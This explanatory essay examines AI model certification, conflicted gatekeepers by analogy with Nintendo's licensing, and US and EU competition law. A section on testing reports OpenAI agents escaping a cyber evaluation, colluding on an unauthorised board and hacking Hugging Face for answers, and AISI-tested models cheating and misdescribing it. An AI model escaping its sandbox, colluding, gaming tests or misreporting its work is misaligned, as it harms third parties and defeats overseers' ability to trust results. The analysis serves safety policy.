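Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which calls loss an excellent research tool but says it covers only the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the training process rewards good results. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored 149, but GPT-4.5 had the lower loss, so a limit on loss would have stopped it first.

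A model can improve for years with little change in its perplexity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's own figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Nearly all the progress between them came from the later stages of training, and perplexity doesn't measure those gains.

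Kaplan also objects that a developer could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. He adds that a limit on the first stage would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites a related point from Anthropic's reply, that companies could spend the waiting time finding better training methods. Davidmanheim accepts that a company could easily sabotage its own score, but thinks perplexity is still harder to game than most alternatives. He may be right, since developers can also train models to do well or badly on ordinary tests.

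Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 60. If one divides the passage into 40 tokens and the other into 60, their losses per token are 1.5 and 1.0, so the second looks better. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Dividing by the number of characters instead would correct for this, and OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment was not hard. But Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that each company also measures loss on its own text, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. A certifier could run every model on the same secret text if developers gave it the raw models that exist before the second stage, which are never shown to customers.

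According to 凤凰网科技, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were among the most capable available. A threshold at that level would have missed them. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) instead propose that companies record what they use all their computing for, and estimate that strong audits could keep errors to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. These records would help show how fast a company was moving, but not whether a particular model was safe.

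Perplexity would be more useful to a certifier as a trigger for further tests than as a pass mark. If a model predicted text better than any previously certified model, the certifier could give it a wider range of tests, even if it had passed the usual ones. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, how much it speeds up AI research, and how well it can evade monitoring. Evasion matters most for a certificate, because a model that can hide its behaviour from monitors may also be able to hide it from evaluators.

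### When testing does the harm

A bad game could not hurt its reviewers or anyone else, but in July 2026 a test of AI models harmed an outside company. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. InternetUA reports that they were looking for the answers to the evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored it. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

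A certifier that tests a model for hacking has to give it the chance to hack, often with its safeguards off. The certifier would need a network with no route to the internet, and people or programs to monitor what the agents do, including what they send one another. Small certifiers might struggle to pay for this. If every platform ran its own tests, models would have more chances to escape, so platforms have a good reason to accept one shared result.

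Requiring a certificate before a model goes on sale would not prevent this kind of accident, since it can happen while the developer is still testing. An audit could at least check how the developer isolates its tests.

Cheating also makes the results harder to trust. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in a set of AISI's cyber tests took banned shortcuts. When AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had cheated, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. AISI found the cheating by having another AI read the full record of each run, and it treats its counts as minimums because that AI may have missed some cases. A certifier would have to check how a model got its score before accepting it, and could not rely on the model's own account.

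### Would a limit on submissions help?

Careful testing takes skilled staff, and Brundage and colleagues list the shortage of qualified auditors among the most urgent problems. One response could be to let each developer submit only a few models, similar to Nintendo's limit of five games a year.

Suppose a certifier can properly test 100 models a year, catching 80 percent of the dangerous ones, and developers want to submit 300, of which 15 are dangerous. If it tests all 300 with the same staff and its catch rate drops to 50 percent, it will certify 7 or 8 dangerous models. If a limit holds submissions to 100, including 5 dangerous models, it will certify one dangerous model. But the other 200 models, most of them safe, will go untested and stay off any platform that requires a certificate.

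A limit per company, like Nintendo's, would not cap the total if the number of companies grew. Developers could also get around the limit by setting up extra companies, as Konami did with Ultra, unless the certifier counted companies with the same owner as one.

The limit on releases would not select for safety either. A developer would drop the models it expected to earn least from, which might be the safest. It might also save up changes for a few large releases, which are harder to test because they add many new abilities at once. Most seriously, a developer that had used up its releases for the year by September might leave a dangerous fault in place until January. Repairs would have to be exempt from the limit, with a quick check that they had not made anything else worse.

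A limit on repeat attempts would be more useful. If a dangerous model has a 20 percent chance of passing each time and the results are independent, a developer that submits it five times has a 67 percent chance of getting a certificate (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). The true figure is probably lower, because the same fault would often show up again. Even so, the certifier should require the developer to change a failed model and explain the change before resubmitting it.

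The certifier could also match its effort to the risk. It might give a short automated check to a small model weaker than those already on the market, and keep its best staff for models with abilities nobody has tested before. Charging developers the full cost of each evaluation would discourage careless submissions and, unlike a limit on submissions, would also pay for more staff. Small developers might then need a discount, because a fee that OpenAI would hardly notice could keep a university group's safe model off the platform.

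## What changes when the gatekeeper also develops AI models?

Nintendo sold its own games on the console it policed, and it earned much more per copy from them than from licensees' games. Similarly, several companies that distribute AI models also develop models that compete with the ones they carry. Such a company can gain by rejecting a rival's safe model or approving a dangerous one of its own. It can also learn rivals' secrets by testing their models, or set a standard that smaller developers can't afford to meet. An outside certifier would remove most of these conflicts, but only if the gatekeeper had to respect the certifier's decisions.

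### Nintendo's own games

Nintendo needed no licence from itself, so the limit of five new games a year did not apply to it. Lunney lists the limit among the terms of the standard licence, along with Nintendo's control over how many cartridges each licensee could sell. Nintendo published all 17 launch games for the American console in 1985, more than three times what a licensee could later release in a year. After that it released only several highly rated games a year, according to Sheff, but this was its own choice.

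Nintendo put its own games through its approval process. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuits Against Nintendo Go to Heart of the Way Japan Competes* reports that Nintendo scored new games from 0 to 40 long before it selected them for publication. The content rules that Tanooki Site reprints cover "both Nintendo and licensee game paks". Nintendo renamed a Russian boxer in its own *Punch-Out!!* from Vodka Drunkenski to Soda Popinski for American players.

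Nintendo evaluated its own games as well as its licensees', and licensees complained about the results. A spokesperson for one licensee told Sheff that Nintendo's games always got the cover of *Nintendo Power* and page after page inside, while licensees were supposed to feel privileged by a mention. Gail Tilden, who worked on the magazine, answered that every game had the same chance and that Nintendo's had earned their coverage with better evaluations. That is a weak defence, since Nintendo did the evaluating. Bing Gordon of Electronic Arts, who thought the ratings largely fair, still said he had seen "a little bit of self-interest".

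Sheff reports that one in three of Nintendo's games was a major success, compared with one in twenty of the licensees'. Nintendo of America chose only a few of the games its parent had released in Japan, so it could leave out the weak ones. It also had a huge marketing budget and its own magazine. The figures don't separate good selection from favouritism, and both probably contributed.

There is some evidence that the evaluators could be generous to outsiders. The highest score they gave an outside product went to the Miracle, a keyboard from Software Toolworks that taught children to play the piano. It sold only modestly, so the evaluators were not simply rewarding likely hits. But the Miracle took no sales from Mario, and it helped Nintendo answer parents who thought video games were a waste of time.

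Nintendo had a strong reason to prefer its own games. In the earlier example, a licensee paid Nintendo $12 for a cartridge and sold it to shops for $25. Nintendo made $5 on that cartridge, so supplying it cost $7. If Nintendo sold its own game to shops for $25, it would make $18 a copy before development and marketing costs. Each time a licensed game took a sale from one of Nintendo's, Nintendo lost $13 and needed about three extra licensed sales to make up for it.

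But Nintendo needed outside games, because a wide choice of games sold consoles. Sheff mentions a Texas Instruments computer that ran only the company's own software and failed miserably. During the chip shortage of 1988, Nintendo cut back its own games as well as its licensees'. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Crisis Forces Publishers to Make Tough Choices* (1988) reports that Nintendo stopped making 12 older games, including a popular version of *Donkey Kong*, and postponed its sequel to *The Legend of Zelda* from February to October.

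Licensees disagreed about whether Nintendo should have this power. Atari Games objected in its lawsuit that Nintendo alone decided how many cartridges each licensee received. Greg Fischbach of Acclaim, which was growing fast under the system, said that without Nintendo's control "there would be no business today", and that he would accept lower sales in exchange for a market that lasted.

### Companies on both sides of the AI market

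Google offers its own Gemini models alongside Anthropic's Claude in its cloud catalogue, and Amazon does the same with its Nova models. Microsoft sells models from OpenAI and Anthropic while developing its own family, called MAI. Amazon and Google have also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns a large share of OpenAI.

These investments make a gatekeeper's motives hard to read. When Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak in Anthropic's Fable and the company took its concern to the government, Amazon distributed Fable, had invested in Anthropic and made competing models. As a distributor and investor, it had a reason to keep quiet, but as a competitor it had a reason to speak up. An outsider could not have told from Amazon's interests alone whether the warning was justified.

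A hosting site such as Hugging Face has a much weaker conflict, because it makes only small models of its own.

### Refusing a safe rival

Suppose customers spend $50 million a year on a rival's model through a cloud company's catalogue, and the cloud company takes a 20 percent commission, or $10 million. The cloud company also sells a similar model of its own and keeps 60 cents of every dollar customers spend on it. If it refuses to list the rival's model, customers move $25 million of their spending to its own model, which earns it $15 million in profit. After losing the $10 million commission, it is still $5 million better off, even if the rival's model is safe.

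The cloud company gains from refusing only if customers move more than a third of the spending to its own model (0.6 × $16.7 million ≈ $10 million). A shift that large is less likely with a well-known rival, whose customers can buy from it directly, than with a small developer that depends on the catalogue.

The next table adds a dangerous rival that is expected to cause $50 million of outside harm. The gatekeeper bears 5 percent of that harm, or $2.5 million.

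| Gatekeeper's result if it admits the rival | No models of its own | Has a competing model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe rival | Gains $10 million | Loses $5 million |
| Dangerous rival | Gains $7.5 million | Loses $7.5 million |

The gatekeeper with no models of its own would admit both rivals, and the one with a competing model would refuse both. Neither would base its decision on safety. A gatekeeper with competing models may therefore keep out a greater number of dangerous models than a neutral one, but its refusal is poor evidence that a model is dangerous.

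The gatekeeper could also get much of the benefit of rejecting a rival's model by testing it slowly. If a model stays competitive for eight months before newer ones replace it, its developer loses a quarter of that time to a two-month wait for test results. Delay is easier to excuse than refusal, since careful testing does take time.

### Approving its own unsafe model

A gatekeeper earns only a commission on a rival's model but keeps all the profit on its own. Suppose its own model earns it $30 million and creates $50 million in expected harm to others. Withdrawing the model would make commercial sense only if the gatekeeper had to bear more than 60 percent of that harm. For a rival's model with the same expected harm and a $10 million commission, the threshold would be 20 percent, or lower if some of the rival's customers switched to the gatekeeper's model.

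The gatekeeper would probably bear a larger share of the harm from its own model, because victims and journalists would blame it as the developer. That may not be enough to deter it from selling the model. If it bore 40 percent of the harm, it would lose $20 million but still be $10 million better off than if it hadn't sold the model.

Most systems for screening outsiders' products leave this problem alone, just as stricter rules for outside developers would not have stopped Atari from overproducing *E.T.*

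### Learning rivals' secrets

Nintendo saw licensees' games before the public did. An AI tester would need to see much more, because a thorough evaluation requires access to the model with its safeguards off, a description of those safeguards and a list of known weaknesses, preferably before release. A competitor with that access would learn when the model was coming out, what it did well and which attacks worked on it. It could also train its own model on the tested model's answers, a technique called distillation.

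Distributors in other markets face similar suspicions. *Do App Stores Impact Competition by Entering Their Own Markets?* (Jamison, Tęcza and Wang, 2023) lists the use of rivals' data to develop competing apps among the charges against Apple and Google. It also cites Zhu and Liu (2018), who found that Amazon was more likely to start competing with outside sellers on products that sold well and had high ratings. Amazon may have used private sales data to choose those products, but ratings are public, and any sensible retailer would be drawn to popular goods.

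Developers might not trust a gatekeeper that competes with them, even if it never misused their secrets. A developer that expected a competitor to read its file would disclose as little as possible, which would make the evaluation worse. An outside certifier could avoid most of this problem by giving the platform only the result and the conditions attached to it.

### Standards that only large firms can afford

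Suppose the gatekeeper raises the cost of its required evaluation from $500,000 to $2 million. A developer with $1 billion in revenue would spend 0.2 percent of that revenue on the evaluation, while one with $10 million would spend 20 percent. If the gatekeeper had based the standard on tests it already ran, its own models might pass with little extra work.

An expensive standard can still be justified if it catches enough dangerous models. Suppose 5 of 100 models are dangerous, and the more expensive evaluation catches 85 percent of them instead of 80 percent. It would catch 0.25 more dangerous models on average for an extra $150 million, or $600 million for each additional one caught. Only a very serious danger would justify that cost. A gatekeeper that raises its standard should be able to show a calculation like this.

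The gatekeeper could also subsidize good developers. In *Quality Regulation on Two-Sided Platforms*, Huang, Lyu and Xu (2022) found that a platform could increase its profits, average quality and number of customers either by subsidizing good developers or by offering its own products, but that only the subsidies always made society as a whole better off.

A catalogue of AI models could subsidize certification by charging a lower commission to developers whose models are certified. If a small developer sold $10 million a year through the catalogue, cutting the commission from 20 to 15 percent would save it $500,000, enough to pay for the cheaper evaluation described above.

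The result for first-party products is directly relevant to companies like Google and Amazon. A platform can profit from adding its own models, and raise its average quality, without benefiting society. Huang and colleagues found no simple rule for when first-party products are better than subsidies. That depends on the products' development cost and on the share of outside developers who are good, but an increase in that share does not consistently favor either option.

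### Evidence from app stores and Amazon

Self-preferencing means that a gatekeeper favours its own products over rivals' on its platform. Apple and Google can both do this because each runs an app store and offers its own apps there. Jamison and colleagues studied what happened to other companies' apps when the store's owner launched an app of its own.

The study used monthly data on 406,900 apps up to May 2021, starting in 2012 for Apple's store and 2014 for Google's. The data covered 30 apps made by Apple and 114 made by Google. For each launch of one of these apps, the study compared other apps in the same category with apps in the rest of the store, in the month of the launch and the month after. It accounted for lasting differences between apps and for changes that affected the whole store.

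| Outcome for other apps in the category | After an Apple launch | After a Google launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Downloads worldwide | Rose about 7 percent | No clear change |
| Downloads in the United States | No clear change | No clear change |
| Active users worldwide, larger apps only | No clear change | Fell about 5 percent |

Jamison and colleagues conclude that the evidence of platforms suppressing rivals is quite weak. They think users were probably just switching to Google's apps, since developers kept releasing apps for Android. After Apple's launches, other developers released more new apps and updated their existing ones more often.

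These results are reassuring about categories as a whole, but much less so about apps that competed directly with Apple's or Google's. A category can hold thousands of apps, many with different purposes. If Apple's launch halved the downloads of 5 close rivals among 5,000 apps, the category's average would fall by less than a tenth of a percent. Jamison and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot detect sabotage of particular rivals with their data.

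Studies of individual launches disagree. Jamison and colleagues describe a study by Foerderer and co-authors that found developers of similar apps released more updates after Google launched Google Photos, perhaps because the launch drew attention to photo apps in general. Wen and Zhu studied three other Google launches and found that developers of similar apps innovated less, and that the threat of Google's entry alone had the same effect. Developers may well compete harder when their market is growing but give up when Google releases a free version of a simple tool such as a flashlight.

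The clearest evidence of self-preferencing comes from Amazon's shop. In a 2023 study of real searches, Farronato and colleagues found that Amazon ranked its own products higher on average than other sellers', and that other observed differences between the products did not explain the gap. Lee and Musolff also found that Amazon displayed its own products more prominently, but thought this often matched what customers wanted.

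Economists disagree about whether self-preferencing always harms customers. In Zennyo's model, it leads platforms to charge sellers lower commissions, which sellers pass on as lower prices. Hagiu and co-authors found that banning platforms from selling their own products would do more harm than good, even where the platforms favoured those products, and preferred banning only the favouritism. Jamison and colleagues doubt that anyone could enforce such a ban cheaply.

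All of this research is about ordinary products, and most of it looks at how visible they are and how much people use them. Being refused a safety certificate would hurt a rival more than being ranked lower in search results. Customers would also find it harder to judge whether the refusal was justified, because they can compare two flashlight apps by trying them but cannot check whether a model would help a stranger make a nerve agent.

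### A certificate that limits the gatekeeper

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes that certifying an AI agent should limit a platform's freedom to refuse it. The paper concerns agents that act inside a person's account, for example by comparing products and placing orders on a shopping site. The site may want to block such an agent to protect its customers' data, or because the agent skips the site's advertisements.

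They compare three arrangements. If the platform decides which agents to admit, it can keep out unsafe ones, but it can also threaten to block a good one after its maker has spent money adapting it to the site. If the user decides, that threat disappears, but the agent's maker has too little reason to prevent harm to other people. Under the third, which they call certified delegation, the platform may refuse an agent that fails a published safety standard but may not refuse a certified one merely because it is automated.

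Economists call the threat in the first arrangement hold-up, and it could affect model developers too. Suppose a developer must spend $6 million adapting its model to a cloud company's systems, and the resulting sales would earn the two companies a total of $10 million. Once the developer has spent the money, the cloud company can demand half the earnings. The developer would get back only $5 million, so it never starts the project, even though the two companies together would have gained $4 million. Nintendo's licensees had some reason to worry about hold-up. The Los Angeles Times reported in 1989 that Nintendo signed contracts for one game at a time, so a developer with a hit had to negotiate again for the sequel.

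In every version of Zhang and Xu's simulations, agent makers invested less under platform control than under user control. Certification did better than platform control in most versions. Zhang and Xu chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the simulations do not estimate how large the benefit would be.

The argument is weaker for AI models in a catalogue. A shopper's agent only uses an account that she already has the right to use, whereas a developer has no existing right to a place in Amazon's catalogue. Zhang and Xu treat a company seeking entry on its own behalf as a different case. Cloud companies also pay for the machines that run each model, so forcing them to list every certified one would be expensive. A narrower rule could bar a gatekeeper from citing safety to refuse a certified model unless it had new evidence. The gatekeeper could still refuse for lack of demand, and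 would presumably give that reason if it wanted to hurt a rival, but at least customers would not be told that the rival was dangerous.

### Why a developer may be the best tester

There is a good argument for leaving the testing to companies that build models. They know how models fail, they have the computers and staff to look for new failures, and they can often tell whether a test found little because the model is safe or because the test was badly run. Amazon's researchers, for example, found a fault in Fable that thousands of hours of earlier testing had missed.

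Nintendo's experience offers some evidence that a gatekeeper's knowledge can help the companies it reviews. Howard Phillips, one of its evaluators, met licensees' designers and compared their games with all the others he had played. Some companies found his advice invaluable, though others thought he was telling them how to do their jobs. Zhang and Xu also accept that platforms know their own security risks and patterns of abuse best. They would let platforms review low-risk products where they have little to gain from excluding anyone.

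This is a strong reason to let developers suggest tests and look for faults, but a much weaker reason to let them decide whether a competitor may sell its model, because a certifier can use a developer's test without giving the developer a vote.

### Rules for a gatekeeper with its own models

The simplest safeguard is to separate the staff who test rivals' models from those who build the gatekeeper's own. Nintendo did nearly the opposite. Sheff describes an office where game testers worked close to the marketing team, and Phillips scored licensees' games, advised on their design and helped decide how much magazine coverage they got. An AI company could give its testers separate computers, record who opened each file and make testers wait a year before moving to model development. These measures would protect secrets fairly well but do less to prevent biased decisions, because the same executives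 would still control the testers' budget and know that a refusal was worth $5 million.

Gatekeepers should have to put their own models through the same tests as rival models and publish the results. Outsiders could then compare refusal rates, but the comparison would be difficult with so few models. Suppose a gatekeeper refuses 10 of 40 rival models and none of its own 10. If its own models had the same 25 percent chance of failing, all ten would pass about 6 percent of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). Its models might also be safer. Having an outside evaluator retest a few models from each group would be more informative.

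Zhang and Xu would require published standards, a recorded technical reason for each refusal, and a right of appeal. In an emergency, a platform could suspend a product immediately, but only for a limited time, and the developer could then fix the fault and reapply. For AI models, some reasons for refusal would have to stay confidential, because a detailed account of how a model helps with a weapon could be dangerous. The developer and the appeal body would need the full record, but the public could have a summary.

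An appeal that only reversed the refusal would come too late to deter much abuse. In the example above, the gatekeeper gains $5 million by wrongly refusing a model for a year. If half of such refusals were successfully appealed, the penalty would have to exceed $10 million to make them unprofitable. A penalty that large could also deter gatekeepers from honest refusals, so it should apply only when they had no reasonable evidence of danger.

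Having an outside certifier decide deals with the conflict more directly. Zhang and Xu favour independent certification under public oversight when the platform competes with the companies it judges. They warn that certifiers can also become too lenient, too strict or too close to established companies. Outside testing also achieves little if nobody has to act on the results. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who wants failed checks reported to the relevant outsiders and a duty to fix what the testers find.

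### Letting rivals test one another

In September 2026, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, called for leading developers to test one another's models before release. According to Rubio-Licht, he named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and wanted three or four leading Chinese companies to take part.

Rivals have a great advantage as testers because they want to find faults. A certifier paid by the developer may pass the model too easily, and the developer's own staff may be under pressure to meet a launch date. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic showed that testing by rivals can work on a small scale when they ran safety tests on each other's released models and published the results.

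Testing before release would be harder, because it would give competitors the secrets described above while they could still use them. With SpaceXAI and four Chinese companies, the group would have nine members, so each new model would go to eight competitors. A rival could also exaggerate a fault to delay a launch. Or the companies might be lenient with one another, since a company that judged a rival harshly could expect the same when its own model was tested. Small developers outside the group would not have this protection, because they couldn't retaliate.

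The risk that rivals will exaggerate faults is the easiest to reduce. A certifier with no models of its own could require a rival that reported a fault to supply the exact prompts and settings, then rerun them. If the attack worked, the rival's motive for reporting it wouldn't matter. To protect secrets, the certifier could run the rivals' tests on its own computers and tell them only whether an attack had succeeded, so that no competitor handled the unreleased model. Testers learn much less that way, because they often find the next attack by reading the model's answers to the last one.

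## Would competition law allow platforms to require a certificate?

In the United States, a company could probably require a safety certificate for AI models on its own platform, unless it had monopoly power and used the rule to protect that power. Several platforms that agreed to refuse uncertified models would take a much bigger legal risk, especially if rival developers influenced the tests. The EU's Digital Markets Act restricts some of the largest platforms even when they act alone, but AI models are not among the services it lists.

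### Acting alone and acting together

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade", so a violation requires at least two parties. If Google decided by itself to list only certified models, it would have made no agreement with a competitor. The Supreme Court has accepted since 1919 that a company may choose whom it deals with, as long as it isn't trying to create or keep a monopoly.

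Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers contracts, including a platform's terms for developers. But courts judge such terms under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Section 2 forbids monopolising a market, which one company can do alone. The most likely defendant would be a platform that has a dominant catalogue and offers competing models of its own. Such cases are hard to win, and Atari Corp. lost the one it brought against Nintendo.

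Courts are stricter about agreements between competitors. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the rule of reason applies to most of them, but a few kinds are illegal "per se", meaning a court condemns them without considering the companies' reasons. The standard examples are agreements to fix prices or limit output. Anyone who wins a private lawsuit under competition law can collect three times the damage suffered.

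### Burners without a seal

A dispute over a private safety seal reached the Supreme Court in *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples* (1961). Radiant Burners made a ceramic gas burner for heating houses. The American Gas Association tested burners and put its seal of approval on those that passed. Its members included gas utilities, pipeline companies and manufacturers of competing burners.

Radiant Burners said it had submitted its burner twice without getting the seal, although the burner was safer and more efficient than some the association had approved. It alleged that the tests had no objective standards and that its competitors influenced them. The utilities then refused to supply gas for unapproved burners, so customers had no reason to buy one.

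Two lower courts dismissed the case because they saw no harm to the public, such as a noticeable fall in total burner sales. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that the alleged joint refusal to supply gas was, by its nature, a type of restraint the Sherman Act forbids. Radiant Burners therefore didn't have to show harm to the public, and its small size made no difference. The Court allowed the case to go ahead but didn't decide whether the accusations were true.

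Suppose Amazon, Microsoft and Google agreed to list only models with a seal from a body in which their own model developers took part. A small developer that failed to get the seal could make almost the same complaint as Radiant Burners. The resemblance would be even closer if the three also agreed not to rent computers to anyone running an uncertified model, because a very large model needs computers as a burner needs gas.

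Later rulings have made the law less severe. In 1985 the Supreme Court limited automatic condemnation of joint refusals mainly to cases where the companies have market power or control something their competitors need. In 1988 it recognised that private safety standards can help competition if they rest on objective expert judgement and members with a commercial interest can't bias the process. A court today would probably apply the rule of reason to a fair certification scheme, but three cloud companies acting together might well have enough power for the stricter rule to apply.

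The Court based its decision on the refusal to supply gas, so a voluntary seal that buyers could ignore, like the one Lunney proposed for Nintendo, would be easier to defend. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Radiant Burners Inc v. Peoples Gas Light and Coke Company*, Radiant Burners also accused the association of getting towns to require the seal by law. That claim would be hard to win now, because American law generally protects companies that lobby for legislation, even for selfish reasons.

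### A letter about boilers

In the second case, people connected with a company used a respected standards body to damage its rival. The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) concerned a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low, since a dry boiler can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Early in 1971 Hydrolevel, whose version had a time delay, won over one of McDonnell & Miller's important customers, Brooklyn Union Gas.

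The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote the safety code for boilers, which 46 states had adopted. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the part of the code about fuel cutoffs. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft the letter in which McDonnell & Miller asked ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code.

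ASME passed the letter to Hardin, who had helped write it. He treated his answer as unofficial, which meant he didn't have to consult the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME employee signed it without checking it and sent it on the society's stationery. The answer said that a cutoff with a delay gave no assurance that the water would stay above a dangerous level. That was wrong, because a delayed cutoff set high enough would still stop the fuel in time. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then told customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code.

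Hydrolevel complained, and in 1972 ASME replied that the code did not prohibit time delays, but customers remained wary. ASME later investigated and cleared its officials without discovering James's part in the original letter. His part came out in 1975, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee. By the time of the trial, Hydrolevel had sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

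ASME argued that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The Supreme Court held it liable anyway, by six votes to three, because Hardin had appeared to speak for the society, whose reputation gave his answer weight. Justice Blackmun reasoned that if ASME were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would be better off not knowing what its volunteers did. The dissenting justices thought this unfair to a non-profit body that received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone. After a retrial over damages, the case settled for $4.75 million.

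An AI certifier would face the same danger, since many of the people best able to test models work for companies that make them. If an engineer on loan from one developer wrote in an email that a rival's model "would not pass", and the rival lost customers, the certifier might have to pay damages, even if it had never formally refused the model. The certifier would need a second reviewer with no connection to either company, and a record of who drafted each question and answer.

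A certifier that honestly misjudged a model would have a much better defence than ASME had. Blackmun noted that ASME's case did not involve a good-faith interpretation reasonably supported by health or safety considerations.

### Protection for standards bodies

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives standards bodies some protection. Courts must judge their standards work under the rule of reason. A body that notifies the federal competition authorities soon after starting the work is also liable only for actual damages, rather than three times that amount.

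The Act covers both writing a standard and testing products against it, so it could apply to certification. But a standards body must develop its standards by consensus, through an open process that balances different interests and allows appeals. A private testing company that wrote its own standard probably wouldn't qualify. Keeping the test questions secret, as Gray Swan does, might also conflict with the requirement for an open process, though a body could publish its standard without publishing the questions.

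The protection also covers only the standards body, not the companies that take part in its work, so the Act would not help three cloud companies that had agreed to refuse uncertified models.

### Does safety count as a defence?

A court might not excuse an agreement between platforms just because it prevents a disaster. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978. As Felstead recounts, an association of engineers had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would endanger the public. The Court called this a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act, because Congress had already decided that competition was good.

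A certificate can still have benefits that a court would count. If it tells a bank which models are less likely to leak its data, developers have to compete on security. Tests for harm to people outside the transaction are harder to defend, because they don't protect the buyer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), quotes an unnamed antitrust expert who says the 1978 decision arguably bars courts from offsetting harm to competition with benefits of other kinds. If so, courts would give little weight to preventing such outside harm, which is the best reason for requiring a certificate. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders, but a company's lawyer couldn't rely on that.

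### The 2026 dispute over slowing AI

These questions became urgent on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposes common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that he asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said companies need not wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin.

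Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make these products. They alleged that Amodei's essay and the supportive public replies from Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself.

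The public replies look like weak evidence of an agreement, because a person can support an idea without promising a competitor to act on it. The common limits that OpenAI's Pachocki later proposed would be much closer to an agreement if companies adopted them. A certification rule differs from a slowdown because a model that passes can go on sale at once, and developers can release as many models as they like. But if platforms adopted the rule together, a developer whose model failed could accuse them of agreeing on whom to exclude, as Radiant Burners did.

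Amodei's request met considerable suspicion. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration dismissed the companies' bid as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian competitor, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The idea had some support in Congress, where senators tried to add an exemption for AI to a defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026).

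Most of the experts who answered the Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the competition authorities. One noted that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Another thought a standards body could work within existing law. At least one was open to an exemption. The Chamber is a business lobby and does not say how many experts answered, so these informed opinions may not represent the profession.

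Companies currently have little guidance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market advocacy group, points out that the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors without replacing them. The agencies have since opened an inquiry into new guidelines, and the institute wants these to cover AI safety. A company can also describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan. But neither guidelines nor a letter would prevent a lawsuit by a state or a private plaintiff, such as the four subscribers, and only legislation could reliably do so.

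### The EU's Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act regulates large platforms without requiring proof that they have harmed competition. It uses "gatekeeper" narrowly, for a company the European Commission has designated because of a particular service, such as an app store, a search engine or an operating system. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above rivals' similar ones, or use rivals' private data to compete with them. App stores must also give developers access on fair and non-discriminatory terms. Fines can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide revenue.

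Apple could probably require a safety certificate from AI apps in its European store, if the standard was reasonable and applied equally to Apple's own apps. American law has no general ban on companies favouring their own products, so applying the standard less strictly to Apple's own apps would usually be illegal in the United States only if it helped Apple gain or keep a monopoly.

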